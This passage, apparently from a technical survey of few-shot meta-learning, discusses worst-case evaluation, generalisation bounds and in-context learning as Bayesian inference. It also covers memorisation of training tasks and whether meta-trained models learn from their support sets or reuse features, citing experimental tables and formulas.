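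They also propose the mean minus three standard deviations, which uses every episode. In their example this is about 38.5%, close to the observed minimum of 37.33%. Only 0.135% of a normal distribution lies below that point, and no distribution can have more than 10% below it. The mean accuracy over the worst tenth of episodes is another compromise. If accuracies are normally distributed, its standard error is about 1.9 times that of the overall mean, so it needs nearly four times as many episodes for the same precision.

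### Training for the worst fraction

A variant of MAML called DR-MAML, which Lv and colleagues build on, aims to reduce conditional value at risk instead of the average query loss. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, adapt to each one and compute its query loss.
2. Estimate the $\alpha$-quantile of these losses.
3. Update the starting weights using only the tasks with losses at or above that quantile.

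With $\alpha=0.5$, the easier half of each batch has no effect on the update. Lv and colleagues changed the second step to estimate the quantile from a smoothed distribution of losses and called the result DR-MAML+.

These methods were tested on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet with an unusual definition of "task". Each task is a group of roughly six to ten classes from which many 5-way problems are drawn. There are only eight groups for training and four for testing.

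| Training method | Mean, training groups | Worst training group | Mean, test groups | Worst test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Worst case only (TR-MAML) | 63.2% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Worst half (DR-MAML) | 70.2% | 63.4% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Worst half, smoothed (DR-MAML+) | 70.4% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 47.2% |

Training for the worst case alone lowered mean accuracy on the training groups by 6.9 points. Training for the worst half did not lower that mean, and it raised accuracy on the worst training group by more than 15 points. On the test groups, it raised the mean by about as much as the worst group, so it improved accuracy overall rather than making it more even across groups. Each score is also an average over many 5-way problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unlucky support set lowers accuracy less after this training.

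When the learners fitted sine curves to ten points, DR-MAML+ had a lower worst squared error than DR-MAML (1.51 against 1.70) but a higher mean (0.59 against 0.54).

The method's main drawback is the extra computation, because with $\alpha=0.5$ it must adapt to twice as many tasks for each update. Lv and colleagues also applied it to MaPLe, a method for adapting CLIP, and improved both average and worst-half accuracy on 150 unseen tasks. However, training took 3.8 hours instead of 2.1 and used 78 gigabytes of memory instead of 42. Their theoretical guarantee is of little use at $\alpha=0.5$, because one of its terms is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the largest possible loss, which makes the guaranteed limit no lower than that loss.

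Concentrating on hard episodes doesn't always help. In *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, training only on episodes of above-average difficulty was among the best options for mean accuracy in 4 of 24 settings, while training evenly across all difficulty levels was among the best in 19.

A more serious limitation of training on bad support sets is that the gains may not carry over to new classes. Agarwal and colleagues used their search to give learners the worst support sets during meta-training. On CIFAR-FS, the SVM's worst-case accuracy rose from 9.74% to 93.47% on tasks from the training classes, but on new classes it went from 5.27% to 4.97%.

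### When the mean is the right measure

A service that labels 100 pictures in each of 10,000 tasks, at an average accuracy of 70%, should expect 300,000 wrong labels, however unevenly they are spread across tasks. If every mistake costs the same, the mean is enough to predict the service's costs. But if a classifier below 60% accuracy is worthless to its owner, the mean is less useful, and the service needs to know what fraction of tasks fall below 60%.

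The mean is also easier to estimate. Noise from a small query set cancels out in the mean, but it makes the worst scores look worse than they are. In the example from Fu and colleagues, this noise would lower the mean of the worst tenth by about 2.5 points. Using more queries per episode reduces this bias, but running more episodes doesn't remove it.

Results from a deliberate search for bad support sets need careful interpretation. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, Agarwal and colleagues report an average of 56.52% for MAML, with what appears to be a standard deviation of 10.85 points. The worst support sets averaged 5.91%, 4.7 standard deviations lower. If accuracies were normally distributed even that far from the mean, fewer than one in 500,000 random draws would do that badly.

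Users don't draw their support sets at random from a dataset. Someone might photograph five objects on the same table in one afternoon, then use the classifier outdoors for a year. This mismatch between support and query pictures could be common in use even if it is rare in a benchmark, and neither the benchmark's mean nor its worst case would measure how often it happens in use. To find out, a tester would have to collect support sets the way users do and report a low quantile of the accuracies alongside their mean.

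## What theory guarantees about new tasks

Test episodes measure the performance of one trained meta-learner. Learning theorists try to establish in advance when low error on the training tasks implies low transfer risk, the expected loss on a new task after learning from its support set. Let $n$ be the number of training tasks and $m$ the number of examples in each.

Baxter studied a learner that chooses one set of features for all its tasks, like the shared early layers of a neural network. Suppose a single task takes about $a$ examples to learn when the learner already has the right features, and let $b$ measure the complexity of the feature sets it can choose from. Then the number of examples it needs per task is

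$$m = O\!\left(a+\frac{b}{n}\right)$$

If the number of tasks $n$ is of order $b$, the chosen features will probably also suit new tasks from the same environment. With $a=50$ and $b=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, a learner with one task needs 10,050 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 150 examples of each, and with 10,000 tasks only 51. The tasks share the examples needed to find the features, but each still needs $a$ examples of its own. Baxter also mentions an early experiment with Bartlett in which a learner acquired a distance measure from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others, much as later researchers did with Omniglot.

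This is a guarantee on Baxter's quantity, though, and not on the transfer risk.

### Few tasks and few examples

A bound on transfer risk has to deal with two kinds of luck. The training tasks may be unrepresentative of other tasks, and the examples may be unrepresentative of their own task. Write $\hat L(h,D)$ for the average loss of a predictor $h$ on a set of examples $D$, and $L_{\mathcal T}(h)$ for its expected loss on task $\mathcal T$. If the learner scores itself on the support sets it adapted to, its training error is

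$$\hat R_{sup}(A)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat L\big(A(S_i),S_i\big)$$

Adding and subtracting the expected support error of a new task splits the difference between transfer risk and training error:

$$R(A)-\hat R_{sup}(A)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T,S}\big[\hat L(A(S),S)\big]-\hat R_{sup}(A)}_{\text{few tasks}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T,S}\big[L_{\mathcal T}(A(S))-\hat L(A(S),S)\big]}_{\text{few examples}}$$

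Training on more tasks shrinks the few-tasks gap but not the few-examples gap. The earlier learner that separates two bell curves at −1 and +1 is an extreme case. With one shot, it labels every support set perfectly, so its training error is zero however many tasks it trains on. Its true error is 25.3%, all of which is the few-examples gap.

Maurer bounded both gaps using stability. A learning algorithm is uniformly $\beta$-stable if leaving out one training example never changes the loss on any data point by more than $\beta$. Maurer applied the idea at two levels. Leaving out a whole training task may change the loss by at most $\beta_{task}$, and leaving out one example of a new task by at most $\beta_{ex}$. If no loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

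$$R(A)\le \hat R_{sup}(A)+2\beta_{task}+(4n\beta_{task}+B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+2\beta_{ex}$$

The bound becomes useful for large $n$ and $m$ if $\beta_{task}$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$ and $\beta_{ex}$ falls as $m$ grows. Maurer gave an example of an algorithm that meets both conditions. It first fits a regression function to each training task. For a new task, it applies all of these functions to each input, then runs regularised least squares on their outputs. Here $\beta_{task}$ is of order $1/n$ and $\beta_{ex}$ is of order $1/m$. But when $m$ is only 1 or 5, a term of order $1/m$ is too large to give a useful guarantee.

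### Scoring on the query set

MAML and prototypical networks compute their meta-training loss on query examples, partly for a practical reason. A nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on its support set that it could learn from, and if a gradient-based learner fits its support set completely, the support loss gives the outer loop no gradient. In *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020), Chen, Wu and colleagues also found a statistical reason.

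The query training error is

$$\hat R_{qry}(A)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat L\big(A(S_i),Q_i\big)$$

The adapted classifier $A(S_i)$ has not used the examples in $Q_i$, so for a fixed $A$ the expected value of $\hat L(A(S_i),Q_i)$ over query sets is exactly $L_{\mathcal T_i}(A(S_i))$. The few-examples gap is therefore zero, and Maurer's bound loses its last term:

$$R(A)\le \hat R_{qry}(A)+2\beta_{task}+(4n\beta_{task}+B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

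(The outer loop does use the query labels, so the trained learner's query error is still somewhat optimistic. The terms in $\beta_{task}$ cover that.)

Chen, Wu and colleagues then argue that training one episode at a time makes $\beta_{task}$ at most of order $1/n$, which gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ that doesn't depend on $m$. They assume that the training tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new task, and that the loss is bounded and changes gradually (Lipschitz continuous and smooth). Strictly, the result applies to something like capped cross-entropy, not to accuracy. An answer is either right or wrong, so if leaving out a task changes whether it is right, the loss on that query changes by the maximum amount.

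For a loss between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and 1,000 training tasks, the bound allows a gap of 0.196 if $\beta_{task}=1/n$. If $\beta_{task}$ were zero, it would allow 0.039, which is also what Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for a fixed learner on 1,000 fresh test tasks. The difference comes from having trained on the tasks, so fresh tasks are better for certifying one particular learner. The theorem is more useful as design advice, because it shows that a gap can close with more tasks even when each has a tiny support set.

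A small gap doesn't mean a small error. The bell-curve learner uses a fixed rule with no meta-training, so its expected query gap is zero at any number of shots, but its error is 25.3% at one shot and 17.1% at five. Chen, Wu and colleagues also note that an upper bound without $m$ doesn't prove that the gap is independent of $m$. In their experiments with 1,000 training tasks, the gap stayed roughly flat as the number of shots grew, both for prototypical networks on miniImageNet and for a gradient-based method on sine curves.

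They compared query scoring with a leave-one-out scheme, which adapts to all but one of the support examples, scores the one left out, and repeats this for each example. The leave-one-out bound keeps a $\beta_{ex}$ term. In the sine-curve experiments, the leave-one-out gap was much larger than the query gap with few shots and fell quickly as shots increased. But the comparison favours query scoring, because each of its tasks has $m$ support examples plus a separate query set, while each leave-one-out task has only the $m$ examples.

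### Is splitting each task's data worth it?

With a fixed amount of data per task, every query example leaves one fewer support example. In *How Important Is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?*, Bai and colleagues (2021) asked whether splitting the data this way is worthwhile. According to Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, Bai and colleagues analysed a linear model whose tasks scatter around a common centre. They found that using all the data for both support and query gave a better constant in the rate of convergence when the model was exactly right, but was biased in general.

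A variant of the earlier one-parameter example shows both effects. The task means have variance 1 around an unknown centre, and each example adds noise of variance 1 to its task's mean. Adaptation moves the parameter halfway from the shared starting point to the support average. The learner has ten examples of each task and must find the best starting point, which is the centre.

If the meta-learner adapts to all ten examples in each task and is scored on the same ten, the starting point that minimises training loss is the average of all the data, which has variance $1.1/n$ over $n$ tasks. If it adapts to five examples (the support set) and is scored on the other five (the query set), the best starting point is the average over tasks of twice the query mean minus the support mean, which has variance $2.0/n$. Both estimates are unbiased, but splitting needs about 1.8 times as many tasks for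 the same precision.

If the learner also learns how far to adapt, and is scored on the support set, it will always adapt fully because that minimises the support loss. Its expected squared error on a new task with one example is then 1.00. Query scoring with one support example would lead it to adapt halfway, reducing the error to 0.50. Sharing the data is therefore efficient for learning the starting point, but in this example it doubles the expected error when used to learn how far to adapt.

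Real meta-learners have to learn some of each, which may be why the evidence is mixed. Reptile doesn't split each task's data into support and query sets, and it scored about as well as MAML on miniImageNet. Chen, Shui and Marchand trained MAML on Omniglot with 16 drawings per character in each task. Accuracy was 97.1% with eight drawings for support and eight for queries, and 96.5% with fifteen for support and one for queries.

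Splitting each task's data into support and query sets loses little on the standard image benchmarks, because an image used as a query in one episode can be a support example in the next. The loss matters much more when each task has little data and can't be resampled so freely, such as when each task is one patient or one person's handwriting.

### Information in place of stability

Uniform stability is a worst-case condition that is hard to verify for a neural network. Since about 2020, theorists have often used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the trained parameters contain little information about the particular data they came from, the learner can't have overfitted much.

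Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, recovered the same two gaps this way. With separate support and query sets, the average gap satisfies

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(\theta;D_1,\dots,D_n)}$$

where $\theta$ is the shared parameters, $D_i$ is all the data of task $i$, and $\sigma$ reflects the spread of the loss (at most ½ if the loss lies between 0 and 1). If the parameters of a learner trained on 1,000 tasks carry 20 nats of information about them, the gap is at most 0.10. A learner that adapts and scores on the same data gets an additional term, of order $1/\sqrt m$, for the information that the adapted parameters carry about their own support set.

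Wen and colleagues published a more general framework in January 2025. Their first theorem, in its tightest form, is

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,I(\theta,\theta_i;z_{ij})}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the adapted parameters for task $i$ and $z_{ij}$ is its $j$th example. In words, the gap is small if a typical training example leaves little trace in the shared and adapted parameters.

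They describe the rate as $1/\sqrt{nm}$, which improves on Jose and Simeone's $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$. I don't think this means that enough tasks could make up for tiny support sets without a split. The rate comes from a version of the bound with $nm$ in the denominator and the total information in the numerator, and that total grows with $n$ because every task has its own adapted parameters. If each set of adapted parameters carries 1 nat of information about its five examples, the $n$ cancels and the bound stays above 0.31 however many tasks there are. Chen, Shui and Marchand, whose earlier bound has the same form, say that the task-specific part does not vanish as the number of tasks grows.

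Wen and colleagues also give an exact result for learners that fit their training data perfectly. Suppose examples are drawn in pairs, a coin toss decides which member of each pair is used for training, and we see only the difference between the learner's errors on the two members. We can tell how the coin landed whenever the learner gets the test example wrong, but not when it gets it right, because both errors are then zero. The error rate on new tasks therefore equals the information, in bits, that the difference gives about the coin. For the one-shot bell-curve learner, we could tell how the coin landed 25.3% of the time.

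This is elegant, but it restates the test error more than it predicts it. Estimating the information requires losses on held-out examples, and averaging those losses already estimates the test error directly.

For MAML-style training with separate query sets, Wen and colleagues' formula gives a bound that falls as $1/\sqrt{n m_{q}}$, where $m_q$ is the number of query examples per task, although their text gives the faster rate $1/(n m_q)$. Their bounds followed the measured gap closely on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these experiments treated each class as a task, so they had very few tasks and were quite unlike N-way few-shot classification.

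### How tight the bounds are

For years theorists proved bounds for meta-learning without calculating them. Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, noted that earlier papers reported no numerical values, and computed several. Their own method, PAC-BUS, learns a probability distribution $P$ over starting weights, and for a loss between 0 and 1 its guarantee is

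$$R\le \hat R_{sup}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}+\beta_{ex}$$

The KL divergence measures how far $P$ has moved from a distribution $P_0$ fixed before training. The square-root term accounts for the gap from having few tasks, and $\beta_{ex}$ accounts for the gap from having few examples. A learner that adapts in a few small gradient steps is stable, which makes the guarantee tighter.

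The guarantee was tested on two small problems. In one, each task was to tell points inside a particular circle from points outside it. In the other, Mini-Wiki, the learner had to match each sentence to one of four Wikipedia articles. The table compares the loss guaranteed at 99% confidence with the loss on test tasks.

| Problem | Method | Guarantee | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | MLAP | 1.054 | 0.165 |
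| Circles | MR-MAML | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| Circles | PAC-BUS | 0.221 | 0.166 |
| Mini-Wiki, 1-shot | FLI-Batch | 0.664 | 0.409 |
| Mini-Wiki, 1-shot | MR-MAML | 0.740 | 0.392 |
| Mini-Wiki, 1-shot | PAC-BUS | 0.500 | 0.392 |

The loss can't exceed 1, so MLAP's figure, which is only an estimate of the bound, guarantees nothing. PAC-BUS's guarantee is fairly close to its actual test loss on both problems. Choosing a learner by its guarantee would still be a mistake, because MR-MAML had the lowest test loss on the circles with a much weaker guarantee than PAC-BUS's. On Mini-Wiki, PAC-BUS's guarantee rose from 0.500 with one shot to 0.510 with five, although its test loss fell slightly.

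The PAC-BUS bound is vacuous on Omniglot. Farid and Majumdar attribute this partly to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights. With 1,000 tasks, the bound's square-root term exceeds 1 once the KL divergence reaches about 2,000. A network with 100,000 weights reaches that value if each weight contributes 0.02.

Chen, Shui and Marchand did compute bounds for a deep network on Omniglot. Older bounds depend on the largest gradient the loss can have. Theirs depends on how much the gradient changes when the query examples join the support examples, which is usually far less. These are their figures for 5-way tasks late in training:

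| Support / query drawings per character | Measured gap | Their bound | Largest-gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 14.4 |
| 15 / 1 | 0.042 | 0.58 | 28.0 |
| 1 / 15 | 0.033 | 1.03 | 137.7 |

The new bound is much tighter than the old one but still 14 to 31 times the measured gap. These ratios are rough because the measured gap fluctuated during training, from 0.0002 to 0.041 in the first setting. The bound is loosest with one support example, the case few-shot researchers care about most.

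### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

All these bounds compare training error with transfer risk. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026; first appeared October 2025) instead splits the transfer risk into parts. It considers a transformer that reads a prompt of input–output examples and predicts the output for a new input. Each prompt comes from its own unknown function $f$, so a prompt is a task and its examples are the support set.

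For squared error, the best possible prediction is the Bayes predictor, the average of $f(x)$ over all functions that could have produced the examples, weighted by their probability given those examples. Any other prediction adds its squared distance from that average:

$$\text{risk}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M(D,x)-M_{Bayes}(D,x))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

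$M$ is the trained model and $D$ the examples in the prompt. The cross term disappears because the Bayes predictor's errors average to zero given $D$.

The earlier one-parameter learner, with task means of variance 1 and a single support example, fits this exactly. Its posterior variance is 0.50. After one gradient step its error was 0.82, so its Bayes gap was 0.32. The gap was almost zero after seven steps and 0.49 after fifty. Better meta-training or a better stopping time can remove the Bayes gap, but only more support examples can reduce the posterior variance, which would be 0.17 with five examples.

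Wakayama and Suzuki's main theorem bounds the Bayes gap after training on $n$ prompts of $p$ examples each. Leaving out logarithms, it is of order

$$J^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{J}{pn}+\frac1n$$

where $J$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the dimension of an example, and $\alpha$ describes how smooth the Bayes predictor is. More features let the network imitate the Bayes predictor more closely, but they take more data to learn. Longer training prompts help with the middle term only, so the number of prompts remains the limit.

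The analysis also allows several types of task, such as linear functions and polynomials. As the examples in a prompt accumulate, uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast. The remaining risk is then no worse than the best worst-case risk achievable if the type were known from the start, so training a model on a mixture of types adds very little risk.

The network in these theorems is much simpler than a real transformer. It averages the features of all the examples with equal weight, a bit like a prototypical network does, while real attention can weight some examples more than others. Ma and colleagues (2025) independently analysed transformers with standard softmax attention.

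### Where benchmarks break the assumptions

**Training tasks share classes.** The task count in the theorems includes only independent tasks, but benchmark papers can produce an enormous number of tasks from a few classes. Chen, Shui and Marchand treat every set of five of Omniglot's 1,200 training characters as a training task, which gives about 20 trillion tasks.

If the classes are independent draws from a large population, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for averages over all subsets applies to a fixed learner. It gives the same bound for $C$ classes as for $C/5$ independent 5-way tasks, rounded down. The last column below gives the resulting margin on accuracy at 95% confidence, which applies even if the learner is tested on every possible set of five classes with unlimited pictures.

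| Dataset | Training classes | Sets of five | Effective tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 64 | 7.6 million | 12 | 35 points |
| tieredImageNet | 351 | 43 billion | 70 | 15 points |
| Omniglot | 1,200 | 21 trillion | 240 | 8 points |

Treating miniImageNet's 7.6 million sets as independent would give a margin of 0.04 points. The 35-point margin is pessimistic because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution of classes, but unlike the 0.04-point margin, it has been proved. For a learner trained on those miniImageNet classes, the margin would also need an allowance for overfitting.

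Chen, Wu and colleagues tested their theory on miniImageNet, with the usual disjoint training and test classes, and reported that the generalisation gap converged to zero as training reached a few thousand tasks. The gap can't stay at zero, because *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* found that fully trained learners are still much less accurate on new classes than on new tasks from the training classes. More episodes from the same 64 classes won't close that gap.

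Some theorems allow for a difference between training and test tasks. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) bounds the expected excess loss of MAML. If the test task is one of the training tasks and the losses are strongly convex, the bound is of order $1/(nm)$. For an unseen task, the bound also depends on the total variation distance between its data distribution and those of the training tasks. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

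Total variation is a poor measure of similarity between image classes. A task about foxes and kettles shares no photographs with a task about pianos and beetles, so the distance between them is 1, its maximum. The distance between red foxes and grey foxes would also be 1. A bound that adds this distance in full therefore can't explain why learning about some animals helps with others.

Wakayama and Suzuki's penalty for a change of inputs is less strict. It grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the inputs of one distribution must move to turn it into the other, so distributions with similar but not identical inputs count as close. However, their result applies to new inputs only when the distribution over functions stays the same, and a new set of classes changes both the inputs and that distribution.

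The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex. The query-set bound doesn't require strong convexity, but it does require a smooth loss, and ReLU units make the loss non-smooth. The largest gradients can also be enormous, which is why the bounds in the Omniglot table range from 14 to 138. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that training finds the network with the lowest possible training error, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

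Information-theoretic bounds allow non-convex losses, but they work poorly for deterministic training, where the parameters can carry unlimited information about the data. Chen, Shui and Marchand therefore analyse a version of MAML that adds random noise to every gradient step, as do Wen and colleagues. On Omniglot, the noisy version matched ordinary MAML's 97.1% accuracy. But each step adds to the information included in the bound. With eight support drawings per character, Chen, Shui and Marchand's bound rose from 0.11 after 200 epochs to 0.28 after 1,800, while the measured gap showed no clear trend.

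## Whether a high score shows learning from the support set

A bound on the score holds regardless of how the meta-learner achieves it. People usually take a high score to show also that the model has learned how to learn. They reason roughly that the model does well on new tasks, and that those tasks couldn't be solved without their support sets.

The conclusion that a model learns from the support set combines two claims, that its answers depend on the support set and that meta-training taught it a good way to use that set. The first can be true without any training, since comparing raw pixels scores twice the chance level on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot.

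### When one function solves every task

A model can ignore the support set whenever it can work out the answer from the query alone. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rotated objects. Each task uses one object, such as a particular sofa, and the model has to work out how far it has turned from a reference position. A picture of an unfamiliar sofa doesn't show which position counts as zero, so the model needs some labelled pictures of it. But a model trained on only 50 objects can memorise all 50 reference positions. It then recognises the object in each query and works out the angle without the support set.

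Yin and colleagues call this memorisation. In its complete form,

$$I(\hat y;\,S\mid x,\theta)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. For a given query $x$ and shared parameters $\theta$, changing the support set $S$ never changes the prediction $\hat y$. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the network can still handle new pictures of its training objects. It fails on new objects.

MAML can memorise the training tasks even though it always takes gradient steps on the support set. If the shared parameters already fit every training task, the support loss is close to zero and so is its gradient. The inner steps then barely change the parameters, and the outer loop has little error left to correct.

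To test this, Yin and colleagues rendered 100 grey-scale pictures of each of 65 objects, trained on 50 objects and tested on the other 15. Each task had 15 support and 15 query pictures, with angles on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested MAML and a conditional neural process, which summarises the support set as a list of numbers and passes that list to a prediction network. The table gives the mean squared error on new objects, with and without a regulariser they designed to discourage memorisation.

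| Method | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Conditional neural process | 8.48 | 2.89 |

If the angles are spread evenly over the scale, always answering 5 would give an error of 8.33. So the unregularised neural process was no better on new objects than a constant guess.

The regulariser limits how much the network can store about its training tasks. It replaces each weight that adaptation leaves unchanged with a normal distribution, and adds a penalty to the query loss:

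$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta_\mu,\theta_\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Storing 50 reference positions requires precise weights, which the penalty discourages, while reading the position from the support set adds nothing to the penalty. If $\beta$ is too small, the network memorises, and if it is too large, the network can't store enough to do the task. Ordinary weight decay helped much less, reducing the neural process's error only to 6.86. The models that memorised also had lower training error than those that adapted, so choosing a model by its training error would favour memorisation.

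In this example, the poor score on new tasks reveals the problem. The score is more misleading when the support set is useful but not essential. Yin and colleagues describe a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task, the medical history is the support set and the current symptoms are the query. A model that ignored the history could still have a respectable average query accuracy on new patients, because symptoms alone are informative, but it would be no better than an ordinary model trained on all patients' data together.

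Memorisation can also be partial. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) tested MAML on sine-curve tasks that each covered a separate interval of inputs, so a single function could fit all of them. The paper reports that MAML memorised the training curves but could still learn new ones to some extent in a few gradient steps. Augmenting the training tasks made MAML adapt faster and more accurately.

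### What random class numbers guarantee

The random class numbers in few-shot classification rule out complete memorisation. If a model scores above chance over many such episodes, its predictions must depend on the support set.

Yin and colleagues removed this protection by giving every training class a permanent number and building each task from one class for each number. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, where chance is 5%, MAML's accuracy on new characters was 7.8% without the regulariser and 83.3% with it. At five shots, MAML without the regulariser averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 22.9 points, which suggests that some training runs memorised and others learned to adapt.

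On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet with permanent class numbers, the regulariser against memorisation raised MAML's accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%. That is only 2.5 points above the 41.1% scored by a nearest-neighbour baseline, which doesn't adapt its features.

When classes are numbered at random in each task, a network needs the support set to score above chance, but it may use it only to find out which class has which number. Five classes can be numbered in 120 ways, so a network that already recognises foxes and kettles needs less than 7 bits of information from the labelled pictures. A network that has never seen a fox also has to learn from them what foxes look like. Both networks could score 70%, so the score alone doesn't show how much a network learned from the support set.

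This may explain a finding in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which reports that random numbering counters memorisation but that the effect is "short-lived". Random numbering makes complete memorisation impossible, so any memorisation that returns later in training must be partial. For example, a network could memorise the training classes and use the support set only to find which number each class has been given. Wang and colleagues distinguish memorisation from a second kind of overfitting, in which the model adapts quickly to a new task but still gets it wrong.

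### Freezing everything except the last layer

If a meta-learner's score depends on adapting most of its network to each task, preventing that adaptation should lower the score. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* tested this on a four-layer MAML network with a separate output layer. The network was meta-trained normally, but at test time the inner steps could change only the output layer. On 5-way miniImageNet, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% at one shot and from 63.1% to 61.0% at five shots. The 5-shot drop is small but larger than the variation between training runs.

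The paper also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. The four convolutional layers scored above 0.9, and the output layer scored below 0.5. The output layer has to change to learn the numbering of the classes.

Two simplified methods followed. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the output layer in training and testing. It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tasks and adapted about four times as fast at test time. NIL ("no inner loop") discards the output layer after training and labels each query by its similarity to the support pictures. It scored 48.0% and 62.2%, so gradient steps at test time brought no clear benefit.

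Meta-training still mattered because it shaped the features. The next table shows results for the NIL rule applied to features from the same kind of network trained in different ways.

| How the network was trained | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once, with no adaptation | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| Not at all (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
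| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |

Training on all tasks at once did worse than not training, which isn't surprising because the class numbers are random. Random weights already gave 32.9% accuracy, almost 13 points above chance.

The paper extends its conclusion to other kinds of meta-learner. Matching networks, for instance, can encode the whole support set jointly, so that each picture's embedding depends on the others. This raised their 5-way 1-shot accuracy only from 41.2% to 44.2%.

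### When deeper adaptation helps

Freezing layers that barely change during adaptation can't affect the score much. MAML took ten steps of size 0.01 in these tests, so the experiment shows that MAML's usual adaptation changes the features little, but not that changing them would be useless.

*Meta-ticket* (2022) describes an experiment with the opposite restriction. BOIL, a variant of MAML, freezes the output layer during adaptation, so the earlier layers have to change a lot for each task. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks came from a different domain.

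*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) combined many training methods with many ways of adapting. The table compares logistic regression on frozen features with fine-tuning the whole network.

| Training | Network | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 4 layers | 51.65% | 60.88% |
| MAML | 4 layers | 55.03% | 64.87% |
| Ordinary classification | 4 layers | 58.26% | 65.12% |
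| Matching networks | ResNet-12 | 58.99% | 67.93% |
| MAML | ResNet-12 | 60.04% | 73.13% |
| Ordinary classification, on ImageNet | Swin-B | 81.04% | 88.16% |

Fine-tuning added between 7 and 13 points, and the largest gain was for a network trained with MAML.

Adapting the network to the support set helps more when the new tasks are further from the training data. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, trained matching, prototypical and relation networks, then fine-tuned them on each support set. When the training and test classes came from the same dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.37 points on average, though it lowered accuracy slightly at one shot. When they came from different datasets, it raised accuracy by 7.69 points. The early freezing experiments used miniImageNet, where the training and test classes come from the same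 dataset, so they tested deep adaptation where it helps least.

### Ordinary training as a rival

A model can learn good features without meta-training. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares four meta-learners with a baseline that never trains on episodes. The baseline trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, freezes its features and fits a new output layer to each support set. A modified version scores each class by the cosine similarity between the picture's features and that class's weights.

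*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* quotes the study's scores on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet as 48.24% for the modified baseline, 46.47% for MAML and 49.31% for relation networks. Deeper networks narrowed the differences between methods when training and test classes came from similar data. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on miniImageNet and tested on bird species, the ordinary baseline beat the meta-learners.

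This result conflicts with the feature comparison above, where ordinary training gave only 39.7%. The details of the baseline probably explain much of the difference. Chen, Wang and colleagues applied the same data augmentation to every method, and warned that earlier studies had underestimated baselines by training them without it. The 2023 table supports their warning, since ordinary classification with four-layer networks gave better frozen features than MAML did. So whether meta-training seems to produce better features depends on how well the researcher trained the baseline.

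### How much comes from the pretrained network

By 2026 the usual starting point was a large pretrained network, often trained on more pictures than any few-shot benchmark contains. Luo and colleagues used FewTrans to measure how much the choice of network matters. They fine-tuned every parameter of ten pretrained networks on the same tasks, with at most ten labelled pictures per class, and averaged accuracy over ten datasets.

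| Pretrained network | Pretraining pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 68.9% |
| Five newer networks | 1 million | 77.4–78.0% |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 79.5% |
| CLIP-base | 400 million, with text | 82.7% |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8% |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3% |

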